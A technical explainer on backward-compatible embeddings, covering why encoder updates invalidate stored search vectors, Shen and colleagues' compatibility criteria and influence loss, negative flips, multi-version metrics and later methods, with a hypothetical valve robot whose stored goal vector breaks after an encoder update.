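# Backward-compatible embeddings: keeping stored vectors valid when the encoder is updated

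## Why do stored embeddings stop working when the encoder changes?

Backward-compatible embeddings are vectors from a new version of a neural network that can be compared directly with vectors saved from an older version. They are needed mostly for search. A search engine for photos or documents runs each file through a neural network once, saves the output as a vector (a list of numbers), and then compares vectors instead of files. When engineers replace the network with a better one, the saved vectors usually become useless, and engineers have to recompute them all. Shen, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon formalised this problem in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) and proposed a way to train the new network so that the old vectors stay usable.

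### How a photo search uses embeddings

A photo app might hold fifty thousand pictures. When a user picks a picture of her cat, the app finds other pictures of cats. To do this, it uses an *encoder*, a neural network that turns each picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector is the picture's *embedding*. In symbols, the encoder is a function φ, and a picture x has the embedding z = φ(x), a point in a K-dimensional space, where K is usually in the hundreds or thousands.

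Training gives the encoder its one useful property, which is that pictures of similar things get embeddings that lie close together. The common measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its commercial encoders, recommends the measure because direction reflects closeness of meaning better than magnitude does. The example there compares sentences about the meaning of life, the purpose of existence and baking a cake. A decent encoder should give the first two a high cosine similarity and the cake sentence a lower one with either.

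On first use, the app encodes all fifty thousand pictures and saves their embeddings as the *gallery*. When the user picks her cat picture, the app encodes only that one, and its embedding is the *query*. The app then computes the cosine between the query and each gallery embedding and shows the pictures with the highest values. Encoding takes the most computation, so doing it only once per picture makes the search fast. According to Shen and colleagues, commercial galleries hold millions of images and sometimes billions. They also group the gallery into classes, such as one class per person in a face search. Each class has a *prototype*, a single vector that represents it, often the average of its members' embeddings, and a new picture goes to the class with the nearest prototype.

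All of this assumes that the query and the gallery came out of the same encoder.

### Why two good encoders disagree

Suppose the app's developer releases a new encoder that was trained on more pictures and is better at telling cats from foxes. Queries now go through the new encoder, but the gallery still holds embeddings from the old one.

Two encoders can both learn that cats resemble cats and still place cats in different parts of the embedding space, because training determines how embeddings relate to one another but not their absolute positions. In the usual method, which Shen and colleagues also use, the network has one extra vector per class. Training adjusts the encoder and the class vectors together until each picture's embedding scores high against its own class vector and low against the others. Some methods drop the class vectors and compare embeddings with each other. In both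 cases, the training objective contains only dot products or angles between vectors that are all free to move.

Now turn everything by the same angle. Let R be a rotation matrix, and replace every embedding and every class vector v with Rv. A rotation satisfies RᵀR = I, so

(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v.

Rotating all the vectors together changes neither the scores nor the value of the training objective. For any good encoder there are therefore infinitely many others that are exactly as good, one for each rotation, as long as the network's last layer can express the rotation. An ordinary linear layer can, and Shen and colleagues' face encoders end in one. Which of these encoders a training run produces depends on chance, such as its random initialization. Two of them can agree on every score but give the same input different vectors, just as two town maps with different directions at the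 top agree on every distance but give different grid references for the town hall.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the old encoder puts cat at (1, 0) and dog at (0, 1), with fox in between. The new encoder's space is the old one rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, which moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x).

| Picture | Old embedding | New embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
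| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Fox | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

In the old column, the cosine similarity is 0 between cat and dog, 0.8 between fox and cat, and 0.6 between fox and dog. The new column has the same three values. An app would return the same pictures in the same order for every search whether it used only the old encoder or only the new one.

Search becomes unreliable when queries from the new encoder are compared with vectors stored by the old one. The new cat query, (0, 1), scores 0 with the old cat, 0.6 with the old fox and 1 with the old dog, so a search for cats returns the dog as a perfect match and ranks the cat last. The new dog query, (−1, 0), scores −1 with the old cat, −0.8 with the old fox and 0 with the old dog. The dog correctly ranks first, but only by luck, and its score normally means that two pictures are unrelated. Every picture scores 0 against its own stored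 vector, because (x, y) · (−y, x) = 0 for all x and y.

Real encoders differ by more than a rotation. A new version usually has different training data and often a different architecture, and it captures some relations that the old one got wrong, so no rotation maps one space exactly onto the other. Some networks output no negative numbers, which rules out most rotations, but the axes can still swap. Cat then becomes (0, 1), dog becomes (1, 0), and both queries return the wrong animal with a perfect score. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (Byun, 2026) describes the embeddings of independently trained models as "not inherently compatible". *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), a paper on attacks against vector search, reports that even two versions of one model family cannot share a database.

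The failure may also be silent. If the old and new vectors differ in length, the dot product is undefined and the software stops with an error. If they have the same length, the search runs without an error and returns ten results with cosines in the normal range. Google's gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 both output 3,072 numbers by default, so you can't tell from a vector's length which model produced it. Yet Google calls the two spaces "incompatible" and tells customers who upgrade to re-embed all their existing data. Vector databases are little help because they treat the embedding model as fixed, according to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), a study of such migrations.

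### What it takes to replace a gallery

The straightforward remedy is *backfilling*, which means running every stored item through the new encoder and replacing the old embeddings with the new ones. For a personal photo library, this is a nuisance. Shen and colleagues point out that many readers will have experienced it when they upgraded their photo software and couldn't use search until the program had reprocessed the whole collection.

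To replace the stored vectors in a large system, the operator needs the original items, and has to fetch them all from storage and run each one through the new encoder. Comparing a query with a billion vectors one at a time takes too long, so large systems also build an approximate index, often a graph that links each vector to some of its near neighbours, and a search follows these links. The links are based on which vectors were close in the old space. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) therefore describes a typical upgrade as both encoding the entire corpus again and rebuilding the index. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) covers only the index, once the new vectors exist, and proposes keeping the old links and repairing those that no longer fit.

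*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* quotes prices of $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens for two of OpenAI's encoders (a token is a word or a piece of one). If documents average 500 tokens, an assumption made for round numbers, re-embedding a billion of them would cost $10,000 or $65,000. For an organisation that owns a billion documents, the encoder's price alone doesn't seem to justify the paper's description of the cost as prohibitive, and Google halves its price for customers who can wait for batch processing. Time is probably the bigger obstacle. The paper estimates that re-embedding a billion documents takes several days on high-end hardware. Meanwhile, the operator must either take the search offline or keep the old gallery and encoder running alongside the new ones.

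Operators who use an encoder through a provider's API do not choose when it changes. Google released the text encoder text-embedding-004 in April 2024. In July 2025, Google announced in *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* that it would shut down the model on 14 January 2026. Google's official list of shutdown dates, *Gemini deprecations*, gives the same date, names gemini-embedding-2 as the replacement, and explains that a shut-down model is completely turned off. By February 2026, developers were reporting "not found" errors from the model in the Google support forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), where a reply confirmed the deprecation.

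A shutdown like this is worse than a drop in search quality. The customers' stored vectors were intact, but searching them required queries embedded by the same encoder, which was no longer available on that service. Customers who had not finished backfilling by then could not search their galleries with new queries there. The only way to keep searching them was through Google Cloud, which sells the company's models through a separate service and lists text-embedding-004 as available until 1 April 2027. The forum reply pointed people to gemini-embedding-001 instead. Anyone who took that advice backfilled once and will have to backfill again to move to gemini-embedding-2, because the two models' embedding spaces are incompatible.

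Stored embeddings keep working when only the model's name changes. The July 2025 announcement said that users of an experimental predecessor of gemini-embedding-001 did not need to re-embed their content. Something similar seems to have happened in November 2026 with the preview version of gemini-embedding-2. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Google's notices, requests for the preview now go to the final model, which uses the same embedding space, so customers can keep their stored vectors.

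### Goals and rewards as stored vectors

Search systems are not the only ones that save embeddings for later. An AI agent can do it too, with a goal.

A hypothetical maintenance robot, simpler than any real one, has the job of leaving a gas valve shut. An engineer photographs the shut valve, the encoder turns the photograph into a vector, and the robot's software saves the vector as a *stored goal embedding*. From then on, the software encodes what the camera sees and selects actions that bring the current embedding closer to the saved one.

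A *reward head* is another way to store a preference. It is a small function that takes an embedding z and outputs a reward, a number for how good a situation is. The simplest version is a vector of weights w, with the reward r(z) = w · z. People label some examples, say 1 for pictures of a shut valve and 0 for pictures of an open one, and training finds the weights that reproduce those labels from the encoder's embeddings.

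The valve example can use the same coordinates as the cat and the dog. The old encoder places the open valve at (1, 0) and the shut valve at (0, 1). The stored goal is therefore (0, 1), and the reward head can use w = (0, 1), which gives a reward of 1 for shut and 0 for open. The developer then installs a new encoder that rotates the space by 90 degrees. An open valve is now at (0, 1), so it matches the stored goal perfectly and earns the full reward. A shut valve is at (−1, 0), so its similarity to the goal and its reward are both 0. The robot's software now selects actions that leave the gas on, even though the goal and the reward head haven't changed and the new encoder may well recognise valves better than the old one did.

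A photo app user who wanted a cat and sees a dog notices the error immediately, but a robot acts directly on the score, so the error may go unnoticed until a valve has opened.

The *reward referent* is the thing or state in the world that a stored vector or reward head is meant to pick out, which here is the valve being shut. The vector (0, 1) picks out that state only when used with the encoder that produced it. The *source record* is the original material used to compute the stored vector or fit the reward head. For the goal, it is the engineer's photograph, and for the reward head, it is the labelled examples. A photo library consists of source records, so its owner can always backfill. A robot whose software kept the vector but deleted the photograph has nothing left to encode. If the labelled examples survive, the engineers can fit a new reward head on the new embeddings, which is equivalent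 to backfilling but requires more training.

Since 2020, researchers have tested ways to avoid backfilling for faces, text, documents and video, and the evidence for retrieval is extensive. The evidence for stored goals and reward heads is much thinner, and much of the case relies on analogy with search. Can the methods that keep a photo gallery searchable after an encoder change also keep an agent's stored goals and reward heads valid when its underlying model changes? And if the scores are still correct after the update, do the stored vectors and heads still refer to what people meant when they made them?

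## When does a new encoder count as compatible with an old one?

The rotated encoder in the cat-and-dog example clearly fails, since a search for cats returned a dog. Real updates usually improve some searches and worsen others, so the operator has to decide whether the result is good enough to skip backfilling. Shen and colleagues gave two definitions of compatibility, one that covers every pair of pictures and one that compares averages. Later papers mostly test the averages.

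### The strict criterion

Write old(x) and new(x) for the embeddings that the two encoders give a picture x, and d for a distance between embeddings, such as one minus the cosine similarity. Under the strict criterion, the new encoder is backward compatible if, for all pictures x and y,

d(new(x), old(y)) ≥ d(old(x), old(y)) when x and y belong to different classes,

d(new(x), old(y)) ≤ d(old(x), old(y)) when x and y belong to the same class.

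Here x is the query and y is the stored picture. The new encoder has to place the query at least as far from every wrong picture as the old encoder did, and at least as close to every right one.

An encoder that meets both conditions can't break a search that used to work. Suppose a correct stored picture was at distance 0.3 from the old query and all the wrong pictures were further away. After the update, the correct picture is at 0.3 or less and no wrong picture has come closer, so a correct picture still ranks first.

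Nobody can check the conditions on a real system. Shen and colleagues point out that a check would have to cover the whole gallery, which is intractable at large scale and in an open-set setting, where new classes keep turning up. A gallery of one million pictures has about a trillion ordered pairs, and checking each one requires knowing the class of both pictures. The check also requires computing new(x) for every picture x in the gallery, which is the backfilling that compatibility is supposed to make unnecessary.

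The strict criterion is also too demanding. Read literally, it includes the case where x and y are the same picture. The old distance is then zero, so the new distance must be zero too, and only a copy of the old encoder passes. Shen and colleagues presumably meant pairs of different pictures, but the criterion is still too strict for those. If the old encoder placed three cats on a line at positions 0, 5 and 10, the new encoder can't move the middle cat without taking it further from at least one of the other two. An encoder could therefore fail even if it were better for every practical purpose.

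Theoretical work still uses the strict criterion as a target. *Stationary Representations* (2024) presents a theorem that encoders trained towards class positions fixed in advance "optimally approximate" the criterion's inequalities, assuming each class clusters more tightly around its position as training goes on.

### The empirical criterion and the update gain

In practice, researchers use what Shen and colleagues call the empirical compatibility criterion. Let M(a, b) be the accuracy of a search when encoder a computes the queries and encoder b computed the gallery. The new encoder is compatible if

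M(new, old) > M(old, old)

on a fixed set of queries and a fixed gallery. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2021), in *CoReS*, call the left side the cross-test and the right side the self-test. The same inequality serves for alignment maps, which are functions fitted after training to carry embeddings from one encoder's space to another's. A copy of the old encoder passes the strict criterion but fails this one, because its accuracy is equal and not higher.

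An invented example shows how the measures work. Of its ten queries, five are cats, one is a fox and four are dogs. A query counts as correct if its top result is the same kind of animal.

| Queries | Old encoder, old gallery | New encoder, old gallery | New encoder, backfilled gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cats | 5 right | 5 right | 5 right |
| 1 fox | 1 right | 0 right | 1 right |
| 4 dogs | 0 right | 3 right | 4 right |
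| Total | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The new encoder passes, since 8 is more than 6. Backfilling would have brought the score to 10, so the operator has got part of the benefit for free. Shen and colleagues measure that part with the *update gain*:

gain = [M(new, old) − M(old, old)] / [M(new\*, new\*) − M(old, old)]

In the example, the share of the possible improvement achieved is (8 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 50%. In the paper's face search, where accuracy rose from 59.34% to 67.23% against a ceiling of 76.88%, it was 45%. The formula applies only when the new encoder meets the empirical criterion.

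In the formula, new\* is the best version of the new encoder that the developer could have trained, usually one without any compatibility requirement. If that requirement makes the new encoder slightly worse, the gain can stay below 100% even after a full backfill. The gain is a ratio, so 50% can mean an improvement of one point out of a possible two or twenty out of a possible forty.

Whether an encoder passes also depends on the test. In *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2022) trained a new encoder on landmark photos with a standard compatibility loss, a training term that rewards agreement with the old encoder. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the right pictures rank near the top. On Google's landmark collection, the new encoder passed, scoring 10.95 on the old gallery against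 9.91 for the old encoder. It clearly failed on photos of Paris, scoring 79.68 against 83.27, and missed by 0.05 on photos of Oxford. Two encoders are therefore compatible only for a particular task, and an operator whose photos look more like the Paris set than Google's collection should not rely on the first result.

The margin can also be very thin. In one of Biondi and colleagues' experiments, Shen and colleagues' method passed although its cross-test accuracy and the old encoder's self-test accuracy both rounded to 0.60. The test had 6,000 image pairs, and chance alone moves an accuracy measured on that many pairs by roughly 0.6 percentage points. Using the same pairs for both tests reduces the noise in the comparison, but the criterion doesn't require a minimum margin.

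### Negative flips

In the ten-query example, the new encoder gets two more searches right overall but fails the fox search, which used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a change from right to wrong a *negative flip* and a change from wrong to right a *positive flip*. The change in accuracy is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of queries. Here there are three positive flips (the dogs) and one negative flip (the fox), for a net gain of two correct searches.

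Yan and colleagues studied classifiers, networks that give each picture a label, and defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip from right to wrong. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to search, but divided by the number of queries that the old system got right. The fox example therefore has a rate of 1/10 under the first definition and 1/6 under the second, so rates from the two papers can't be compared directly.

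Flips are common even when the network design and training data stay the same. Yan and colleagues trained two copies of one network design on the same million-image dataset from different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If each network is right on half of those pictures, replacing one with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of all test pictures and leaves average accuracy unchanged.

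A much better model still makes some new errors, though at a lower rate. When Yan and colleagues moved to a larger network with more training data, the error rate fell from 35.34% to 23.81%, but 3.56% of the test pictures went from right to wrong. About 15.1% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, so the update broke roughly one picture for every four it fixed.

A low flip rate may only mean that the new model makes few mistakes overall, so Yan and colleagues divide it by the rate they would expect if the two models made their mistakes independently. That expected rate is the old accuracy times the new error rate. For the ten queries, it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the observed 0.10 is 83% of the expected rate. For two small networks of the same design, the figure was about 30%, which means they share many of their mistakes, but far from all.

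Training for compatibility barely reduced flips in Yan and colleagues' test. Retraining the small network without any precaution gave a flip rate of 6.44%, and retraining it with Shen and colleagues' method gave 6.39%. Adding a loss that pulled the new network towards the old one, with more weight on the pictures that the old one had right, lowered the rate to 2.35% but slightly increased the error. Averaging sixteen networks for both the old and the new model lowered it to 1.70%, but few operators could run sixteen networks for every picture. All of these numbers come from classification, where there is no stored gallery, so they are only indirect evidence about search. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

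Search has a source of flips that classification lacks, which is a gallery that mixes old and new embeddings. Zhang and colleagues studied this in *hot-refresh* upgrades, in which the operator switches queries to the new encoder at once and backfills the gallery gradually. During the backfill, a new query may be closer to the new embedding of a wrong picture than to the old embedding of the right one. They counted flips in the top result as the backfill went on and found that standard compatibility training produced markedly more than their own method, which adds a penalty for this case. In one set-up, average accuracy rose steadily throughout the backfill while the standard method's flip rate stayed clearly higher. They did not count flips that remain once the backfill is complete.

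### More than two versions

Encoders rarely change only once. If an operator never backfills, the gallery ends up with embeddings from several versions, and the newest encoder has to work with all of them. Biondi and colleagues put the results in a *compatibility matrix*. The entry in row i and column j is the accuracy when version i computes the queries and version j computed the gallery. The ten-query example needs a third version to fill one:

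| Query encoder | Version 1 gallery | Version 2 gallery | Version 3 gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 6 | | |
| Version 2 | 8 | 10 | |
| Version 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

The self-tests are on the diagonal and the cross-tests below it. For full compatibility, each cross-test has to exceed the self-test at the top of its column. Two averages summarise the matrix:

- *Average multi-model compatibility* (AC) is the share of cross-tests that pass. Here 8 and 7 both beat 6, but 10 does not beat 10, so AC is 2/3.
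- *Average multi-model accuracy* (AM) is the mean of all the entries, here 51 out of 60, or 85%.

In the example, version 3 fails against the version 2 gallery even though it gets every query right, because no score can exceed a perfect one. It passes against the version 1 gallery even though it does worse there than version 2 did. A user whose photos are all in that gallery would see accuracy fall from 8 to 7.

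The two averages can also lead to very different conclusions. Biondi and colleagues report that, after nine upgrades of a face encoder, their method has an AC of 0.58 (26 passes out of 45) and Shen and colleagues' method has 0.09 (4 out of 45), with almost the same AM for both.

AC counts passes but doesn't measure how badly a cross-test fails. *CL2R* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2022) therefore added two signed averages. *Backward compatibility* (BC, in the paper's narrow sense) is the newest encoder's accuracy on each older gallery minus that gallery's self-test, averaged over the older galleries. In the example this is ((7 − 6) + (10 − 10)) / 2, or half a query in ten. *Forward compatibility* (FC) is each version's accuracy on the previous gallery minus its accuracy on its own, averaged over the updates. In the example this is ((8 − 10) + (10 − 10)) / 2 = −1, so backfilling at each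 update would have gained one query in ten on average. In the paper's test with ten successive training stages, two of the older methods both had an AC of 0.04, but one had lost more than three times as much accuracy as the other, with a BC of −0.130 against −0.037.

### Worst cases, rare classes and the size of a distance

All the measures researchers can compute are averages or counts over a sample, so they give little protection against the worst case. Zhang and colleagues' largest query set had 750 queries. Even if a test of that size found no flips, the true flip rate could still be about 0.4% (at 95% confidence), or 4,000 broken searches per million. The operator can't easily find these cases in advance either. Yan and colleagues found that flipped pictures tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but the estimate didn't separate them clearly from the rest. An update can also make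 a model less resistant to deliberately altered inputs, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss as a separate kind of flip.

An average can hide failure on a rare class. Accuracy on foxes fell from 100% to zero, but foxes are a tenth of the queries, so the overall score fell by ten percentage points. The operator could report accuracy for each class, though with a single fox query they can't tell whether the new encoder handles foxes badly or failed by chance. A class with no test queries isn't measured at all. Biondi and colleagues keep the queries and the gallery fixed in *CL2R* because a gallery can grow in endless ways and each might change the score. This makes versions comparable, but it leaves out any class that users add later.

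Finally, search accuracy depends on the order of the distances, not their size. Suppose a cat query was 0.2 from the nearest stored cat and 0.5 from the nearest dog, and the new encoder changes these distances to 0.3 and 0.6. The cat still comes first, so only the strict criterion is affected. But if the app hides matches beyond 0.25, it no longer shows the cat. Shen and colleagues' face verification test, which checks whether two photos show the same person, does use a threshold. But they report the share of true matches accepted at a fixed rate of false ones, so the threshold is reset for each pair of encoders, and a general drift in distances needn't lower the score.

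This gap probably matters more for stored goals and reward heads than for search, although the experiments here cover only search and classification. The valve robot's software might count the job as done when the cosine similarity between the camera's view and the stored goal passes 0.95. If an update lowers the similarity of a shut valve from 0.97 to 0.90 and leaves an open valve at 0.4, the shut valve still ranks far above the open one, but the robot keeps trying to shut it.

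## How does a compatibility loss work, and what does it cost the new encoder?

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an encoder that passes these tests, because its objective stays the same when all the vectors rotate together. To keep the old gallery, a developer has to constrain that rotation. Shen and colleagues did so by adding one term, the *influence loss*, to the training objective. Most later methods modify this term or try to undo its side effects.

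### One encoder, two classifiers

The class vectors that a network has during training form a *classifier* on top of the encoder. With a vector w_c for each class c, it turns an embedding z into a probability for each class:

p_c = exp(s w_c · z) / Σ_k exp(s w_k · z)

The scale s makes the probabilities sharper. The usual training objective, *cross-entropy*, sums −log p for the correct class over the training pictures. Each picture's term is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. A search system needs only the encoder, so the classifier can be discarded after training.

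Shen and colleagues keep the old classifier and use it to train the new encoder:

1. Each training picture goes through the new encoder and the new classifier, which gives the ordinary loss.
2. The same embedding also goes through the old encoder's classifier, whose weights stay frozen. This gives a second loss.
3. Training adjusts the new encoder and the new classifier to reduce the sum of the two.

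In symbols,

L = L(new classifier, new encoder) + λ L(old classifier, new encoder),

where λ sets how much the second term counts.

In the cat and dog example, the old classifier's vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, and the scale s is 5. An encoder rotated by 90 degrees puts a cat at (0, 1). Its own classifier has rotated with it, so the ordinary loss is only 0.007. But the old classifier gives this picture a 0.7% probability of being a cat, so the influence loss is 5.0. Without the rotation, both losses would be 0.007, so only the influence loss penalizes the rotation.

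This objective links new embeddings to old ones only indirectly, because no term compares the two. The old training run pulled the old cat embeddings towards the old cat vector, so a new embedding near that vector should also be near those embeddings.

The old classifier has no vector for a class that it never saw. The simplest solution is to apply the influence loss only to the old training pictures. Shen and colleagues also tried two ways of using the new ones. The first is to *synthesise* the missing vector by running the old encoder on the pictures of a new class and averaging the embeddings. The second uses *soft labels*. From the old embedding of a picture, the old classifier might score an unknown person as 60% Anna, 30% Ben and 10% Carl. The influence loss then trains the new encoder to produce an embedding that gets the same scores from that classifier.

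The method needs the old classifier, and both encoders must be trained with a classification loss. The old encoder doesn't change. Like the old classifier, a reward head is a frozen function that takes embeddings, so the method could in principle train a new encoder to work with an old reward head, but Shen and colleagues tested it only on searches for faces and people.

### The face experiment

The training data was IMDB-Face, a collection of about 1.7 million photos of 59,000 celebrities. The old encoder was trained on a random half of the identities and the new one on all of them. Both used the same network design and produced embeddings of 128 numbers. The test used IJB-C, a benchmark with about 130,000 images of 3,531 people. Its search score is the share of people in the gallery whom the system identifies correctly when the threshold is set so that 1% of searches for people outside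 the gallery return a false match. Its verification score is measured with one false match allowed per 10,000 non-matching pairs.

| Training of the new encoder | Search, old gallery (%) | Verification against old embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (old encoder kept) | 59.34 | 77.86 |
| Independent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distance penalty | 0.50 | 3.10 |
| Influence loss, old classes only | 67.23 | 80.25 |
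| Influence loss, soft labels for new classes | 69.02 | 80.34 |
| Influence loss, synthesised vectors for new classes | 70.70 | 80.59 |
| Independent, with full backfill | 76.88 | 86.96 |

The independent encoder, which is the best of them after backfilling, is useless on the old gallery. The distance penalty, the obvious alternative to the influence loss, adds to the loss the squared distance between the new and old embeddings of each old training picture. It scored almost as badly. Shen and colleagues suspect that the penalty is too local and restrictive. Its weight must matter too, since a heavy enough penalty should produce a near copy of the old encoder and a score near 59.34, which would still fail the empirical criterion.

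The influence loss can do better than a distance penalty because it uses the correct labels. Suppose the old encoder placed a badly lit photo of Anna near Ben's photos. A distance penalty pulls the new embedding of that photo towards Ben's too, while the influence loss pulls it towards Anna's old class vector, which is near most of her stored photos.

Shen and colleagues also tried a method from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. The method labels the added images with the old network's predictions and trains on those labels. It scored 59.27, slightly below the old encoder. The labels of the new classes therefore contribute a lot. The best of the three versions of the influence loss gets 65% of the possible improvement without backfilling.

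### Two changes that broke it

The method still worked after several changes to the network. A deeper new encoder scored 68.71 on the old gallery, and a deeper one that produced 256 numbers instead of 128 scored 69.45. For the longer embeddings, Shen and colleagues fed only the first 128 numbers to the old classifier.

An apparently smaller change, adding a ReLU after the new encoder's output to replace negative numbers with zero, sharply reduced the search score to 17.73. The paper attributes this to the shift in the distribution of the embeddings, and the geometry makes that plausible. A vector of 128 numbers can have 2¹²⁸ patterns of plus and minus signs, and a ReLU leaves only the pattern with no minus signs. In two dimensions, if an old class vector is at (−0.6, 0.8), the best non-negative embedding is (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. If the class vector is at (−1, 0), no non-negative embedding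 has a cosine above zero with it.

In the other failure, the old encoder had trained with a plain softmax loss and the new one with a cosine margin loss, which requires the right class to win by a margin. The new encoder scored 45.46 on the old gallery, below the old encoder's 54.16. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the drastic change in the form of the loss. But a third pairing, from *normalised* softmax to cosine margin, passed with 71.16 against 64.32. Plain softmax uses the dot product, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction, while normalised softmax and cosine margin use only direction. An influence loss can probably align the old and new encoders only if their similarity scores measure the same thing. An operator can check this, and the range of signs, before paying for training.

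### Looser targets

A single vector per class is a crude summary of an old gallery. Black cats and white cats, for example, may form two separate clusters whose average falls in the empty space between them. Some stored embeddings are also wrong. Several groups have therefore replaced the frozen classifier with a more flexible target.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Neighborhood Consensus Contrastive Learning for Backward-Compatible Representation*, compare each new embedding directly with many old ones. They reject the strict criterion as more than compatibility needs and ask instead that

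d(new(i), old(j)) < d(new(i), old(k))

whenever i and j belong to the same class and k to another. Like search accuracy, this condition concerns only the order of the distances. They call it the minimal constraint for matching the old accuracy, but it isn't minimal. An encoder that met it for every triple would rank every right picture above every wrong one, and no encoder can do that if the old gallery has a dog vector in the middle of the cats.

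Wu and colleagues use a *contrastive* loss, which is lower when a new embedding is closer to old embeddings of its own class than to those of other classes. Each same-class pair has a weight of ½(1 + the cosine between the two old embeddings). For a new photo of a black cat, a stored black cat with an old cosine of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95, and an outlier with an old cosine of −0.4 gets 0.3, so the photo's new embedding moves mainly towards its own cluster. A second loss applies the same comparison to the outputs of the new classifier, and a filter removes old embeddings that don't clearly belong to any class. The method doesn't need the old classifier, which a company may not have if it bought its old encoder from a supplier. Wu and colleagues claim the best results of their time on benchmarks for recognising the same person or vehicle across cameras, and say that the new model's own accuracy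 improved in most cases.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary-aware Backward-Compatible Representation via Adversarial Learning in Image Retrieval*, train a second network, the *discriminator*, to predict whether an embedding came from the old or the new encoder, and train the new encoder to make those predictions wrong. If the discriminator can't tell the embeddings apart, the two sets have similar distributions. That isn't enough for search, because the discriminator could fail completely even if the new encoder swapped the old positions of cats and dogs.

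To keep each class near its old position, a boundary loss draws a circle around each old class centre and penalises a new embedding only if it lies outside the circle of its own class. The outermost old embedding sets the initial radius, so one mislabelled photo could make the circle far too wide. Training can therefore move the radius towards a fixed threshold. If the outermost embedding is 0.9 from the centre and the threshold is 0.4, the radius can settle anywhere in between. Pan and colleagues found that the discriminator helps early in training but harms the new encoder's accuracy later, so they reduce its influence as training goes on.

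A third family of methods aligns class centres. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (Seo, Uzunbas and colleagues, 2023) summarises LCE, a 2021 method, as having one loss that matches the centres of the old and new classes and another that keeps each new class compact. UniBCT, a later method, cleans the noisy old embeddings before training the new encoder to match them.

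These losses are hard to compare fairly because, as Pan and colleagues point out, earlier papers used different datasets and settings. Pan and colleagues retested five methods under one protocol on landmark photos, and their own method won in most settings. They also scored each method on how much accuracy the new encoder lost, but their formula makes that loss look tiny. It divides the loss by the full accuracy and passes the result through a function that turns zero into 0.5. Shen and colleagues' basic face encoder would score 0.49, against 0.50 for an encoder that had lost nothing, yet its loss is 17% of the 17.54 points that the update could have gained.

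### What the new encoder loses

The influence loss trains a new encoder to fit the vectors of a worse one. Byun describes the old embeddings as a "weaker and noisier" target than the new encoder's own. Shen and colleagues' table shows a small drop in accuracy from compatibility, although their abstract says there was none. After a full backfill, the independent encoder scored 76.88 in face search, the encoder with the basic influence loss 73.86, and the one with synthesised class vectors 74.40.

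These figures divide the 17.54 points between the old encoder and the best new one into three parts:

| What happened to the 17.54 points | Basic influence loss | With synthesised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gained at once, on the old gallery | 7.89 | 11.36 |
| Available only after backfilling | 6.63 | 3.70 |
| Lost even after backfilling | 3.02 | 2.48 |

The reduced accuracy in the last row doesn't affect an operator who never backfills and never adds a photo. But most galleries grow, and searches among the added photos compare new embeddings with new embeddings, so they have the reduced accuracy from the first day. An operator who intends to backfill within a month may well prefer the independent encoder, despite the inconvenience until then.

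The amount of accuracy the new encoder loses by being compatible varies. Compared with the basic version, using synthesised vectors improved both the score on the old gallery and the new encoder's own score. On Market-1501, a pedestrian-recognition benchmark, the compatible encoder's own score was 60.1, against 60.3 for the independent one, although the gain on the old gallery was also small, from 42.9 to 45.0.

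Suppose the old encoder couldn't tell huskies from wolves and put both at (1, 0), but the new encoder can distinguish them. The new encoder's ordinary loss pushes the two apart, while the influence loss pulls both towards (1, 0). After training, huskies and wolves end up closer together than they would be without the influence loss.

### Is the conflict built in?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *BT²* that some conflict is unavoidable, and offer a proof. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are stored pictures of one class, q is a query of the same class, and the old embedding of q lies on the line between the old embeddings of x₁ and x₂. Under the strict criterion, the new embedding of q must be at least as close to both stored embeddings as the old one was, so it has to stay where it is.

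The argument extends to any number of stored pictures and takes one line. Write q for the old embedding of the query, q′ for the new one and x_i for the stored vectors, all of length 1. If q lies between the stored vectors, it is a sum Σ a_i x_i with positive weights a_i. The strict criterion says that q′ · x_i ≥ q · x_i for every i. Multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up:

q′ · q = Σ a_i (q′ · x_i) ≥ Σ a_i (q · x_i) = q · q = 1.

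Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are the same, so q′ = q.

In practice, q usually lies a small distance ε outside the span of the stored vectors. The same reasoning then gives cos(q, q′) ≥ 1 − 2ε², so when ε = 0.1 the new embedding can turn by at most 11.5 degrees. Zhou and colleagues give a slightly stricter bound, equivalent to 9.9 degrees, but it can't be right, because the reflection of q across the plane through x₁ and x₂ is exactly as close to both stored vectors and is 11.5 degrees from q. The error doesn't affect their conclusion.

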